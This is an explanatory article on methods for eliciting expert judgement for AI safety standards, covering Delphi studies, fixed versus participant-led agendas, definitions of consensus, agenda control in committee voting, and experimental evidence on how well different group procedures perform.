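# How to Gather Expert Judgement for AI Safety Standards

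## What expert elicitation is and why AI safety standards depend on it

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for asking people with relevant knowledge for their judgements, how uncertain they are, and their reasons. US agencies have used it for decades when data were scarce and a decision could not wait, for example on the health effects of air pollution and on nuclear waste. People who write safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are in much the same position, because they have to say how a developer should test a powerful system and which results should delay its release. Many of the harms they want to prevent have never happened, so they have no accident record to consult and ask experts instead. The answers they get depend a good deal on how they ask.

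### Standards and the bodies that write them

A standard is an agreed document that sets out requirements, methods or guidance for repeated use. Formal standards come from recognised standards bodies. The definition in *Consumers and Standards*, a guide from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), requires both consensus and approval "by a recognized body". Formal standards are voluntary until a regulator writes them into law, as Malaysia has done with standards for 31 categories of household appliance.

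A government agency can publish a guideline on its own authority, without a vote of national bodies, and usually does so as advice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, opened a draft guideline, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment on 24 November 2026. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI, and "uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, for instance to make a weapon. A code of practice describes how organisations can meet a duty, and its force depends on the law or membership rule behind it. Companies that sign the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, for example, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

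The labels overlap. ISO counts codes of practice among the forms a standard can take, and *Concepts, terms, definitions*, from the Croatian standards body HZN, puts standards, codes of practice and even regulations under the heading "normative document". For anyone gathering judgements, the label matters less than who has the final say over the text. National bodies decide on an international standard, while an agency decides on its own guideline.

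The main organisers are these:

- ISO and its sister organisation for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), bring together national standards bodies and write information technology standards through a joint committee.
- CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their standards can support EU law.
- NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department, publishes guidelines and measurement methods and also prepares "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it offers to standards bodies.
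- CAISSI is NIST's centre for advanced AI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute and had the name CAISI until 2026.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and convened the drafting of the EU code.
- The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks.
- Academic groups, such as MIT FutureTech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, run studies of expert opinion but have no standard of their own to issue.

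According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's job is to evaluate AI capabilities that may threaten national security and to work with NIST staff to help industry develop voluntary standards. Its older names are still in use. The latest name fits an executive order in which President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence", which Dinner (2026) traced through NASA's internal documents in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself*. The centre's place in government may be changing, as Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would go to work at the White House.

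### Why measurement cannot set a risk threshold

People writing a standard for how much risk of catastrophe a developer may accept before it has to hold back a model would naturally start with a measurement. For example, an uplift study might show that novices with access to the model complete twice as many steps of a dangerous laboratory procedure as novices without it.

That result is about steps in a test. To turn it into a probability of mass deaths, somebody has to judge how many people would attempt the procedure, whether the laboratory steps were what had been stopping them, and how often other safeguards would catch them. There is no set of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate those numbers. Even if everyone accepts the resulting probability, somebody still has to decide whether it is too high. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) uses risk managers'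 terms to separate these two tasks. Risk analysis means examining a risk's causes, consequences and likelihood, and risk evaluation means deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, with each expert rating only the kinds they knew. The experts estimated the probability that each risk would lead to a catastrophic outcome within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. Even when the experts assumed that companies and governments would take pragmatic precautions, their average estimate was above 10% for five of the risks and above 5% for all 24. A standard with a 10% limit would therefore flag five risks and one with a 5% limit would flag all of them, but the data give no reason to prefer either limit.

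Saeri and colleagues call their 10% line "a descriptive reference level" and say that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it. They add that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That seems right, but the two frameworks they cite come from US agencies that manage dams, so the line depends on what those agencies decided the public should tolerate, and somebody has to make the equivalent decision for AI.

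The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) assigns scientific questions to experts, and questions of values and preferences to appointed or elected decision-makers with advice from stakeholders. The task force acknowledged that the two overlap, since a scientist who picks a cautious default estimate has already made a value choice. Some surveys of AI experts ask directly where the threshold should lie. The answers may be well informed, but they mix a forecast with a preference, and a reader cannot separate the two unless the organiser asked for them separately.

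### What makes a procedure an elicitation

The EPA task force set a demanding minimum. The organisers need an unambiguous question, a formal protocol that guards against known biases, and a shared summary of the evidence for the experts. They then record each judgement formally, typically with an independent interviewer, and express it as a number, usually a probability. The task force did not fully consider Delphi studies and other less quantitative methods, but said they could be suitable when the aim is not a probability. Work on AI standards needs the wider definition at the start of this section, because much of what standards writers want from experts, such as a list of hazards or the wording of a test, is not a quantity.

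The task force proposed a "clairvoyance test" to check that a question is unambiguous. A question passes if an all-knowing being could answer it without asking what it means. The task force's example was a homeowner who wants to know the concentration of lead in the soil "at my home". The clairvoyant would have to ask how deep, within what boundary, whether to include the ground under the paving, and how moist the soil should be. "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" also fails the test. The severity scale of Saeri and colleagues does far better, but it leaves a gap between two levels. The level below "catastrophic" ends at a loss of $10 billion and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion, so a clairvoyant who foresaw a loss of $50 billion could not classify it. The team, which reports this gap, raised the threshold for "catastrophic" after a pilot because some risks already cost more than $10 billion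 a year.

Expert elicitation uses numbers because words like "likely" are ambiguous. Morgan reports in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that when senior members of the EPA's Science Advisory Board assigned probabilities to such words, the lowest probability they attached to "likely" varied by a factor of about ten thousand. Two committee members can therefore agree that a harm is "unlikely" while having very different probabilities in mind.

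Morgan also warns that elicitation works only where somebody has predictive expertise, and he doubts that such expertise exists when outcomes depend on individual and social behaviour. This is a serious concern for AI, because a standard may require judgements about both technical capability and human behaviour, such as whether a model can explain a laboratory technique, which is mostly a technical matter, and whether anyone will use it to kill people.

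### Consultation, voting and negotiation

Standards bodies have several other ways of hearing from experts, and it is easy to mistake their products for elicited judgements.

Consultation is an invitation to comment on a text or question, usually open to anyone and without a method for combining the answers. NIST is taking comments on its uplift draft until 22 February. A hundred comments might reveal errors in the draft, but they would not show what share of experts holds a given view, because people choose for themselves whether to comment. In elicitation, the organiser picks people to cover the main schools of thought and asks them all the same questions. This group is not meant to be a representative sample of experts either.

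Under the 2026 ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' joint rulebook, a draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating national bodies are positive and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative. Abstentions do not count, and a body may not make its yes conditional on changes. The tally does not record how confident each national body is, because one that is barely persuaded casts the same vote as one that is certain.

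In negotiation, the parties look for wording they can all accept, and ISO/IEC require time for this before the final ballot. A delegation may accept a clause it thinks is mistaken in return for another it needs. Such trades help produce a usable text, but they can hide what the delegations believe. An elicitation should leave disagreement visible. Morgan generally advises against merging experts' answers into one distribution, because if the experts reason from very different models, the result may represent nobody's judgement.

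### Two design choices

The organiser of an elicitation has to decide who controls the questions. With a predetermined agenda, the organiser fixes the questions, categories and order before the experts take part. In a participant-led structure, participants can add, drop, redefine or reorder the questions. With either structure, the organiser can have participants answer once or make the process iterative, with answers, questions or drafts revised over several rounds.

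| | One pass | Several rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Organiser sets the questions** | One-off survey; panel workshop | Delphi study |
| **Participants can change the questions** | Open workshop that stops at its first list of topics | Open workshop whose participants return to the list and redraw it |

A panel workshop, where invited speakers discuss topics from a printed programme, belongs in the same cell as the one-off survey despite the different format. In an open workshop, participants start with a broad problem and decide how to break it into parts. Many real processes fall between the rows. For example, Morgan gives experts cards naming factors that might affect the quantity in question, plus blank cards so that they can add or combine factors. The organiser still runs the exercise, but the experts help choose the factors.

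The Delphi method is a series of anonymous questionnaires in which each round after the first shows participants a summary of the previous one. The organisers write the questions, define the terms, choose a rule for what counts as agreement and recruit a panel. Panel members answer alone, giving ratings and, ideally, reasons. The organisers then remove the names and send back the spread of ratings together with the reasons. Each member sees how their answer compares with the others and may keep or change it. The cycle repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle, and the organisers report the final ratings and any remaining disagreement. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and pre-filled each person's earlier answers to save effort; 214 of the 272 experts completed all three.

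The experts could revise their answers but not the questions, so further rounds could not fix a badly framed question. The 24 risks came from an existing taxonomy, and the panel could not add to them. The list included risks to the welfare of AI systems, but none of the ten areas of harm on the severity scale covered harm to an AI system. The instructions told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several replied that their ratings reflected uncertainty about the framing, and the team left the item out of its main charts. Some Delphi studies open with a round of free suggestions, which moves them towards the lower row of the table, but in the usual design the organiser leads an iterative process.

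### Two meanings of feedback and of consensus

"Feedback" can mean two things. Comments are what participants send to the organisers about a draft or a process. Controlled feedback is the summary of group answers and reasons that organisers return to participants between rounds. Organisers have a different duty in each case. ISO/IEC oblige committees to respond to every comment they receive on a draft. In a Delphi study, the organisers have to represent the group's views fairly, and they have some power over how those views appear because they choose what to show. Saeri and colleagues sent participants histograms of the ratings and the raw written reasons with summaries on top, and used language models to help write the summaries. Including the raw text was a sensible precaution because it let sceptical panel members check the summaries.

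"Consensus" is a more confusing term, because it can mean different things in a Delphi report and on a standards committee. In a Delphi study, it means agreement above a stated numerical threshold. For ratings on a five-point scale, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median and more than 60% to fall exactly on it. They applied this rule to questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, but not to the probabilities of catastrophe. The experts disagreed sharply about those probabilities, so the averages given for them do not imply agreement.

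In a standards committee, consensus is general agreement without sustained opposition. ISO/IEC specify that this opposition must concern substantial issues and come from an "important part of the concerned interests". They also specify that consensus need not be unanimous. It requires no set percentage of agreement. The committee's leadership judges whether consensus exists, and must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition but need not succeed.

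Suppose a panel of 100 people rates a proposed safeguard from 1 to 5. Sixty-two give it a 4, thirty give it a 3 or a 5, and eight give it a 1. This counts as consensus under the numerical rule of Saeri and colleagues. But if those eight are the only panel members who would have to operate the safeguard, and they maintain their objection from meeting to meeting, a committee chair could reasonably find that the panel has not reached consensus.

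## The arguments for fixed agendas and for participant-led ones

In a Delphi study, the eight people who would have to operate that safeguard could do little except rate it low. If the organiser had let them change the question, they might have split the safeguard into a part they could run and a part they could not, which might have resolved their objection. But some of the panel would then have rated a different proposal from the rest, and the organiser could not have added up the ratings. The case for participant-led agendas starts from the first of these effects, and the case for fixed agendas starts from the second.

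### The case for fixing the questions

The usual first argument for a fixed agenda is that an organiser can combine answers only if everyone answered the same question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, shows that even a small difference in the question can matter. About 1,700 respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another 774 estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. If each researcher had chosen the wording, the combined forecast would have depended on how many chose each version.

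In *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently*, Bordley (2009) argues that experts often think about the same problem in quite different ways, and that forcing them to use one set of categories can make their probabilities less informative. He offers a method for combining probabilities that experts have given over different categories. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* presents another method, which lets forecasters skip events they would rather not judge. It did well against rival methods on real forecasting data.

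So the questions do not have to be identical, but the organiser has to know how they relate. If one expert divides AI accidents by cause and another by industry, only their totals can be compared, unless somebody also judges how often each cause leads to accidents in each industry. Relating even two questions can be hard. The survey team wrote both of its questions and still could not explain the gap of about 70 years between the answers. The gap might come from the definitions, from an instruction that only the "tasks" version included, or from the specific occupations that respondents to the other version had to consider first.

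Fixed questions also allow comparison over time. The forecast for "every task" was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so almost all of the change came in the last year. Critics object that a fixed question keeps its bias from year to year. In 2023, some respondents named the year by which they would give a 50% chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for years that the organisers had picked, and their answers implied 34 years. Both figures are below the 37 years of the combined 2022 forecast, so the forecast shortened under either format, but the number of years, which a person setting a risk threshold needs, depends heavily on the format.

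A fixed list also leaves out any risk that nobody had noticed when the organiser wrote it. Organisers can deal with this by repeating a few old questions among new ones. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) returned for the first time to a question from its first panel survey, held in summer 2025. It had asked about robotics, security and other subjects in between.

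The third argument is that a fixed agenda helps a process finish on time. The organiser can tell experts how many questions and rounds to expect. If participants can reopen any question, they may still be redefining "serious incident" when the standard is due. However, a panel with a fixed agenda can finish on time and still have answered the wrong question. One compromise is to let participants change the questions at the first meeting and then fix them. This protects the deadline, but experts who find a flaw in the questions at a later meeting can't correct it.

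Finally, a fixed agenda makes it easier to show that the process was fair. An organiser who publishes the questions, their order and the counting rule in advance can show that every expert got the same treatment and that nobody rewrote a question after seeing the answers. The list can still be biased, since an organiser could leave out a risk that its sponsor creates, but outsiders can see a published list and object before the answers come in. When the questions change during a meeting, outsiders have to work out from the minutes who changed what.

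### The case for letting participants change them

Organisers cannot list problems they have not thought of, and experts who see a list tend to overlook what is missing. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested this in *Fault Trees*, first published in 1978. They showed experienced mechanics a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into seven main branches, such as the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems", and asked them to divide 100 imaginary breakdowns among the branches. A second group saw the same diagram with three branches missing. They should have put all the breakdowns from those branches under "all other problems", but they put far too few there. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later set of experiments, people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not adjust fully. An organiser who adds an "other" box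 to a list of AI risks should therefore not expect it to capture much of what the list leaves out.

But participants forget things too. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked MBA students to write down everything that mattered in choosing a business school, a choice they had all recently made. The 62 students who completed the task correctly listed 7.4 objectives on average. They then saw a master list of 28 and ticked an average of 13.6 as relevant to them, 7.6 of which they had left off their own lists. Ten percent had left out their most important objective, and 71% had left out at least one of their top five. Siebert and Keeney (2015), in *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, similarly found that people listing their options on their own came up with fewer than half of them. A workshop that starts without a prepared list might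 miss a large part of what its participants know.

These results are a good argument against relying on participants alone, but not for using a list written only by the organiser. Bond and colleagues built their master list partly by talking to earlier MBA students. In a follow-up, *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (2010), they found that people listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when they saw category names or when the experimenters warned them that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better.

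An organiser could use both findings by having experts first write private lists, then showing them the categories with a warning about gaps, and only then showing them a master list they can amend. Private lists also help because groups mostly discuss what everyone already knows, as experiments on unshared information show. The research on lists only covers decisions about people's own lives or companies, so specialists listing the ways a model could fail may do better or worse than the people studied.

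Categories also affect the answers of people who don't notice anything missing. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), found that people's probability estimates lean towards equal shares for whichever events the analyst lists. They suggest that people start with equal shares and then adjust too little. For example, someone estimating the probability that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may think of two cases and start near one half, but someone estimating each day's probability of being the hottest may think of seven and start near one seventh. If a list has four kinds of AI misuse and one kind of accident, someone who starts with equal shares puts 80% of the probability on misuse before considering any evidence about AI.

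The answer format can matter even more. According to a forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), in a 2023 survey by the institute the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with the odds of some other events as examples, the median was about 750,000 times lower.

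Participants' own categories would also steer answers, and nobody would have tested them. The best check is to give randomly chosen halves of the panel different categories or formats and report how their answers differ. This requires an organiser who controls the questions, though participants can still supply one of the versions.

### How the order of votes can decide the result

Organisers can also steer a result by choosing the order of votes. Suppose three experts have to choose between options A, B and C. The first ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so each option loses to one of the others. If the experts vote according to these rankings, first on two options and then on the winner against the third, the third option always wins.

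| First vote | Second vote | Result if experts vote honestly | Result if experts think ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Winner against C | C | B |
| B against C | Winner against A | A | C |
| A against C | Winner against B | B | A |

With honest voting, the option that enters last always wins, so a chair who wants C only has to start with A against B. But experts may vote strategically. The first expert can see that if A wins the first vote, C will win the final, which is that expert's worst result, and that if B wins the first vote, B will also win the final. So the first expert votes for B, and B wins overall. A chair who expected honest voting therefore doesn't get C, but the order still decides the winner, as the last column shows.

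How much power the chair keeps in larger problems depends on the procedure. Much of the older theory held that far-sighted voters greatly reduce the chair's power. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) disputes this because the theory covered only one type of agenda, while real committees use many. Under the successive procedure, a committee takes the options one at a time and stops at the first that a majority prefers to carrying on. According to *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025), earlier work had shown that any option that can win under some order of paired votes can also win under some successive order, so the successive procedure gives the chair at least as much power. A chair who knows everyone's rankings can easily find such a successive order using a method from *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015), whose running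 time grows only with the number of voters times the square of the number of options.

A flexible agenda can make this problem worse if the chair is the one who can change it. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) modelled a chair who picks each proposal after seeing the previous vote. An earlier version, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022), includes an example with four options. The chair ranks them wxyz, from best to worst, and the status quo is z. The three voters rank them zwxy, xyzw and yzwx, so all three prefer the status quo to w, the chair's favourite. If the chair has to announce the whole sequence in advance and the voters think ahead, the best the chair can get is x, but a chair who can adapt over three rounds gets w.

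The chair first proposes y in place of z. The voters know that the process will end at w if they accept y and at x if they reject it. Two of them prefer w to x, so y passes. The chair then proposes x and finally w, and no voter makes a mistake at any step.

The result assumes that for every option except the chair's favourite, there is another that both the chair and a majority prefer. In the standard spatial model, which places policies along one or more dimensions, this almost always holds with three or more dimensions and usually fails with one or two. A draft clause that combines a risk threshold, a testing schedule and a reporting duty has three. The model also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's preferences, which is rarely true of a standards committee, although straw polls bring it closer. Giving each member a veto would block the manoeuvre, because the second voter would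 refuse the last step from x to w. The consensus rule of ISO and IEC offers weaker protection because it does not give each member a veto.

The chair's power also depends on a deadline. In earlier models, which Ali and colleagues discuss, voters who can reconsider without limit severely constrain the chair. A chair therefore gains from holding several rounds with a firm end, and even from inventing a reason to stop. This complicates the argument that a fixed agenda is good because it finishes. A published sequence protects participants from a chair who adapts the agenda as the meeting proceeds. A right to reopen decisions also protects them, but it may require giving up the deadline.

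In standards work, this matters when a committee can require only one of, say, three test methods. It matters less when the options lie on a single scale, such as risk thresholds of 1%, 5% and 10%. If these were A, B and C, the third expert would have to prefer both extremes to the middle, which would be odd.

Often the final choice is between one draft and no standard. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo*, analysed local spending votes in which voters either accept a proposal or get a fallback level, usually set by law. Suppose most of a committee wants monthly safety tests but would take yearly tests over none. If the only draft requires yearly tests, they will vote for it. The worse the fallback is for the majority, the further the drafter can move from what they want. An ISO or IEC ballot looks much like this because it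 bans conditional yes votes, though national bodies can negotiate beforehand.

The voting example does not apply to estimates of facts. List (2014) treats these as a separate problem and gives the example of climate experts who have to merge conflicting opinions into one view for a government. If three experts put the probability of a laboratory accident at 2%, 10% and 30%, the median is 10% whichever number the organiser reads first. The order of the questions may still influence the experts' estimates psychologically, and an organiser can test for this by varying the order.

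### Shared ownership and a memo to NIST

The last argument for participant control is that people support what they helped to frame. This matters for voluntary standards, which have no effect if companies ignore them. NIST made a version of the argument in a 2023 speech about its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, when it described a "tremendous" reception for a text that built on the work of many people in the room. The speech does not compare this reception with that of a framework NIST wrote alone, so it is not evidence that taking part caused the support. People who helped to write a text are also unreliable judges of its quality, and those who can spare the time to help may be the ones who gain from a weak standard. Supporters can reply that adoption is still valuable, as long as nobody mistakes it for evidence that the standard is right.

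A critic of NIST's workshops makes the opposite complaint. In *Synthesizing Expert Knowledge on AI Safety Risks* (2024), a short memo on the code-sharing site GitHub, a user with the name xpe addresses the agency's "Head of AI Safety" and calls the usual workshop formats "inadequate". The memo is one individual's argument and contains no data. It has four charges:

- Predetermined, inflexible agendas keep participants from reframing the problem.
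- Feedback methods may burden staff and bore participants.
- Workshops put too little emphasis on building shared risk models, which hinders shared learning.
- Participants have little say over the results.

The first criticism applies only "to the extent" that agendas are inflexible, and xpe does not name a workshop where they were. The memo suggests five other methods: argument mapping, joint models of how risks cause one another (Bayesian networks), scenario planning, system mapping and prediction markets. Prediction markets are an odd remedy for rigid agendas, because a question's wording must stay fixed while people trade on it.

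The memo's most useful proposal is that NIST should form hypotheses about the methods and test them experimentally. NIST could test the first charge by randomly assigning similar groups to fixed or open agendas, then having judges who do not know which agenda each group had count the distinct, credible hazards it found. For the second, it could record staff hours, participants' time and who leaves early, but it would need a questionnaire to measure boredom. NIST could easily check from a workshop's output whether it produced a shared model. Finding out whether the model helped anyone learn would be harder, and would require testing participants before and after and comparing them with a group that built no model.

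NIST's drafts provide evidence on the fourth charge, some of it against xpe, so no experiment is needed. PubKGroup's *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework* reports that participants in NIST's second workshop on the framework discussed an initial draft at length and that NIST asked for comments on it. Anyone could compare that draft with the final text and count how many of the changes were ones participants had asked for.

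## Experiments and scored estimates: which group procedures work

Since the 1950s, researchers have run the kind of experiment xpe wants from NIST. They have similar groups use different procedures to answer questions with known answers, then compare the errors. Procedures that collect private estimates, let people see each other's reasons and then collect private estimates again tend to do slightly better than ordinary meetings. But most of this evidence comes from students answering trivia questions, so it is an unreliable guide to how specialists would judge an AI risk.

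### Delphi against meetings and simple averages

Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend the Delphi method to companies trying to build human-level AI, mostly for practical reasons. The method combines different viewpoints, and experts can take part remotely and anonymously. It is harder to establish whether it also makes the answers more accurate, and the first experiment could not do so.

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer ran that experiment at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute that worked for the Air Force. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), they said their aim was to obtain the most reliable "opinion consensus" of a group. They asked seven experts, four of them economists, how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction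 of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. After several rounds of questionnaires, they ranged from 167 to 360. The highest answer went from 100 times the lowest to about twice the lowest, but nobody could check whether the new range contained the true number.

RAND therefore turned to questions with answers in an almanac. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes experiments in which students estimated quantities such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. The students did not know the answers but knew enough to make a reasoned guess. Guesses at the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000. The students then saw the group's median and quartiles and guessed again. More often than not, the group's median became more accurate, but it improved much less than the guesses converged.

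The distinction matters because readers of a Delphi report can mistake a narrow final range for knowledge. Dalkey found that the medians were further from the truth than random scatter among the students could explain. The students' guesses erred in the same direction, and averaging does not remove a shared error.

Häder's *Zur Evaluation der Delphi-Technik* (1996) reports two Delphi studies, with 20 and 32 participants, in which experts estimated how the German public had answered survey questions. Over the rounds, the error shrank on 37 of the 58 estimates and grew on the other 21. On 12 of the 58, the true value lay outside the range of the experts' final answers.

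RAND also compared Delphi with conversation. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered 20 questions. For each question, one group talked face to face and the other used anonymous questionnaires. The questionnaire answer was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion answer on 7. This is weak evidence for questionnaires, because 20 tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. In a second experiment, 23 people went through one round of feedback and then talked in groups of two or three. The feedback improved the group's median on 8 questions and worsened it on 4. The conversation then improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8. Dalkey concluded from these and similar results that discussion more often than not makes group estimates worse. The two RAND experiments support only the weaker claim that discussion did not help much.

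Sackman (1974), who worked at RAND, argued in *Delphi Assessment* that nobody should use Delphi until experiments had scientifically established its principles. Woudenberg (1991) reviewed 14 studies and concluded, in passages that Häder quotes, that accuracy depends largely on things other than the method, such as the group leader's ability, the participants' motivation and the quality of the instructions.

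Gene Rowe and George Wright reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). They found that Delphi beat a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. It beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. They found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures.

These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a tally counts a small study the same as a large one and leaves out the size of the effect. In their later chapter, *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, Rowe and Wright (2001) break down the 12 wins over simple averages. Five studies reported significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, though two of them may have used the same data. The other seven found gains that were not significant or that appeared only for some questions or kinds of panel. Overall,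 the evidence may suggest that Delphi usually helps a little and seldom does harm.

### A direct comparison of four procedures

Graefe and Armstrong (2010) tested four procedures in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each procedure, and most groups had four to six members. Each group had an hour to answer the same ten factual questions with percentages. For example, the groups estimated what share of the US population was 65 or over in 2000, given that the share was 4.1% in 1900.

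In the ordinary meetings, students talked until they had a group answer. In the nominal groups, members wrote private estimates, discussed them around a table and then wrote new private estimates, whose median became the group's answer. In the Delphi groups, members worked on separate computers for two rounds and saw each other's estimates, confidence ranges and written comments between rounds. In the prediction markets, students used play money to trade contracts that paid out according to the correct answer, and the last price counted as the group's estimate.

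| Procedure | Average error, in percentage points | Questions significantly better or worse than meetings | How participants rated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 better, 0 worse | Most confidence in the answers, but most disagreement |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | 1 better, 1 worse | Best on seven of eight ratings |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 0 better, 3 worse | Worst on six of eight ratings |
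| Ordinary meeting | 7.21 | | Second on six ratings, but least confidence in the answers |

The overall differences were not statistically significant. Delphi's average error was 22% lower than that of the meetings, which would be a useful improvement if real, but 11 groups per procedure are too few to tell. The results for single questions also need caution, because the team made 30 comparisons with meetings and one or two would probably have come out significant by chance. Before the experiment, eight specialists in these methods submitted predictions, and none expected meetings to beat any of the structured procedures.

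The ratings are more useful to someone who has to recruit volunteers. People liked talking to each other, especially when they could also write down their own view in private. They found the markets by far the hardest procedure to take part in. The students in the meetings enjoyed cooperating but had the least confidence in the result. Graefe and Armstrong suspect these students knew that the group had not shared all its information.

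According to the same paper, there is no evidence that satisfied groups are more accurate. An organiser might still choose the nominal group over Delphi, because the two were about equally accurate and busy experts may be more willing to take part again.

The experiment's conditions also favoured meetings. The students were equals, and none had special knowledge that the others needed. Conformity is a greater risk in a committee that includes a regulator, the company it regulates and a junior academic. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, Graefe's wider study of the same procedures, adds a field experiment on long-term forecasting, in which prediction markets performed as well as Delphi.

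### What to send back between rounds

The feedback participants see between rounds seems to matter more than the procedure's name. Rowe and Wright describe studies that compared Delphi panels with people who answered the same questions again without feedback, and found that feedback made the answers no better or even worse. But in most of this research, the feedback was only a mean or median, without arguments.

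Rowe and Wright ran an experiment in 1996 to separate the two kinds of feedback. Some participants answered again with no feedback, others saw the group's averages, and the rest saw other people's reasons without any averages. Accuracy improved most among the people who saw reasons. They changed their forecasts less than the other participants did, but their changes tended to bring them closer to the truth, while the others' changes did not.

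We would expect this if seeing an average mainly puts social pressure on people. Someone who estimated 30% and learns that the median is 10% finds out that their estimate is unusual, but gets no evidence that it is wrong. Written reasons can supply that evidence. If the majority's reasons are weak, a well-informed dissenter can also see that and has grounds to keep their estimate.

New facts also help. *The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970) found that more detailed statistics about the group improved accuracy no more than the median and quartiles did. When one relevant fact was added to the statistics, accuracy rose significantly and people changed more of their answers. An organiser with spare time between rounds would therefore probably do better to look for a missing fact than to prepare more detailed statistics.

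In classical Delphi, only experts whose answers fall outside the middle half of the group's answers give reasons. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking everyone, since two experts can give the same number for different reasons. If one expert puts a risk at 5% because attackers are rare and another because safeguards are strong, a new study of safeguards should change only the second expert's estimate. A record of the experts' reasons may therefore be more useful than the number to whoever has to update the standard.

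The research is less clear on how many rounds to run. In one study accuracy improved up to the third round and then fell, and in another it improved up to the fourth. Rowe and Wright suggest three, and advise against adding rounds to force agreement when experts have fundamental reasons to differ. Two studies found no clear difference in accuracy among panels of 3 to 11 people, so panel size seems to matter little within that range.

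Expertise probably matters more, although few experiments have used experts. In a 1971 study by Jolson and Rossow, staff of a computing company and naval personnel answered factual questions over several rounds. Their accuracy rose on questions from their own field and fell on other questions. Panels on AI risk could have the same problem, because they often ask a machine-learning researcher about biology or a lawyer about cyberattacks. People who know little about a question have no good reason to resist the group's median, which may come from others who know just as little.

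### Why groups miss what only one member knows

A standards body invites different specialists because each knows something the others do not. Experiments on "hidden profiles" suggest that ordinary discussion is a poor way to draw out that knowledge. In a hidden profile, the group has enough information to find the best option, but each member's share points to a worse one.

Garold Stasser and William Titus published the classic experiment in 1985. Groups of four students read profiles of three candidates for student president and chose one. The researchers had written the profiles so that candidate A was the best, with eight good qualities and four bad ones. When every student read the full profiles, 83% of the groups chose A. In another condition, every student read about all four of A's bad qualities but only two of the good ones, and each student got a different two. Each group still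 had all eight good qualities between them, but only 24% chose A.

This happens partly because, in a group of four, anyone can bring up a fact that everyone knows, but only one person can bring up a fact that nobody else knows. The problem is worse because people tend to defend the preference they arrived with, and they find a fact more credible when somebody else in the room can confirm it.

A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found the same pattern across 65 studies of more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Whether groups talked face to face or by computer made no difference, so moving a committee online is unlikely to help.

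Disagreement at the start seems to help. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported in 2006 that groups found the best option more often when their members arrived with different preferences, even if none of them preferred that option. People who disagree have to explain themselves, and in doing so they share some facts that only they knew. This supports the usual advice to pick experts from rival schools of thought.

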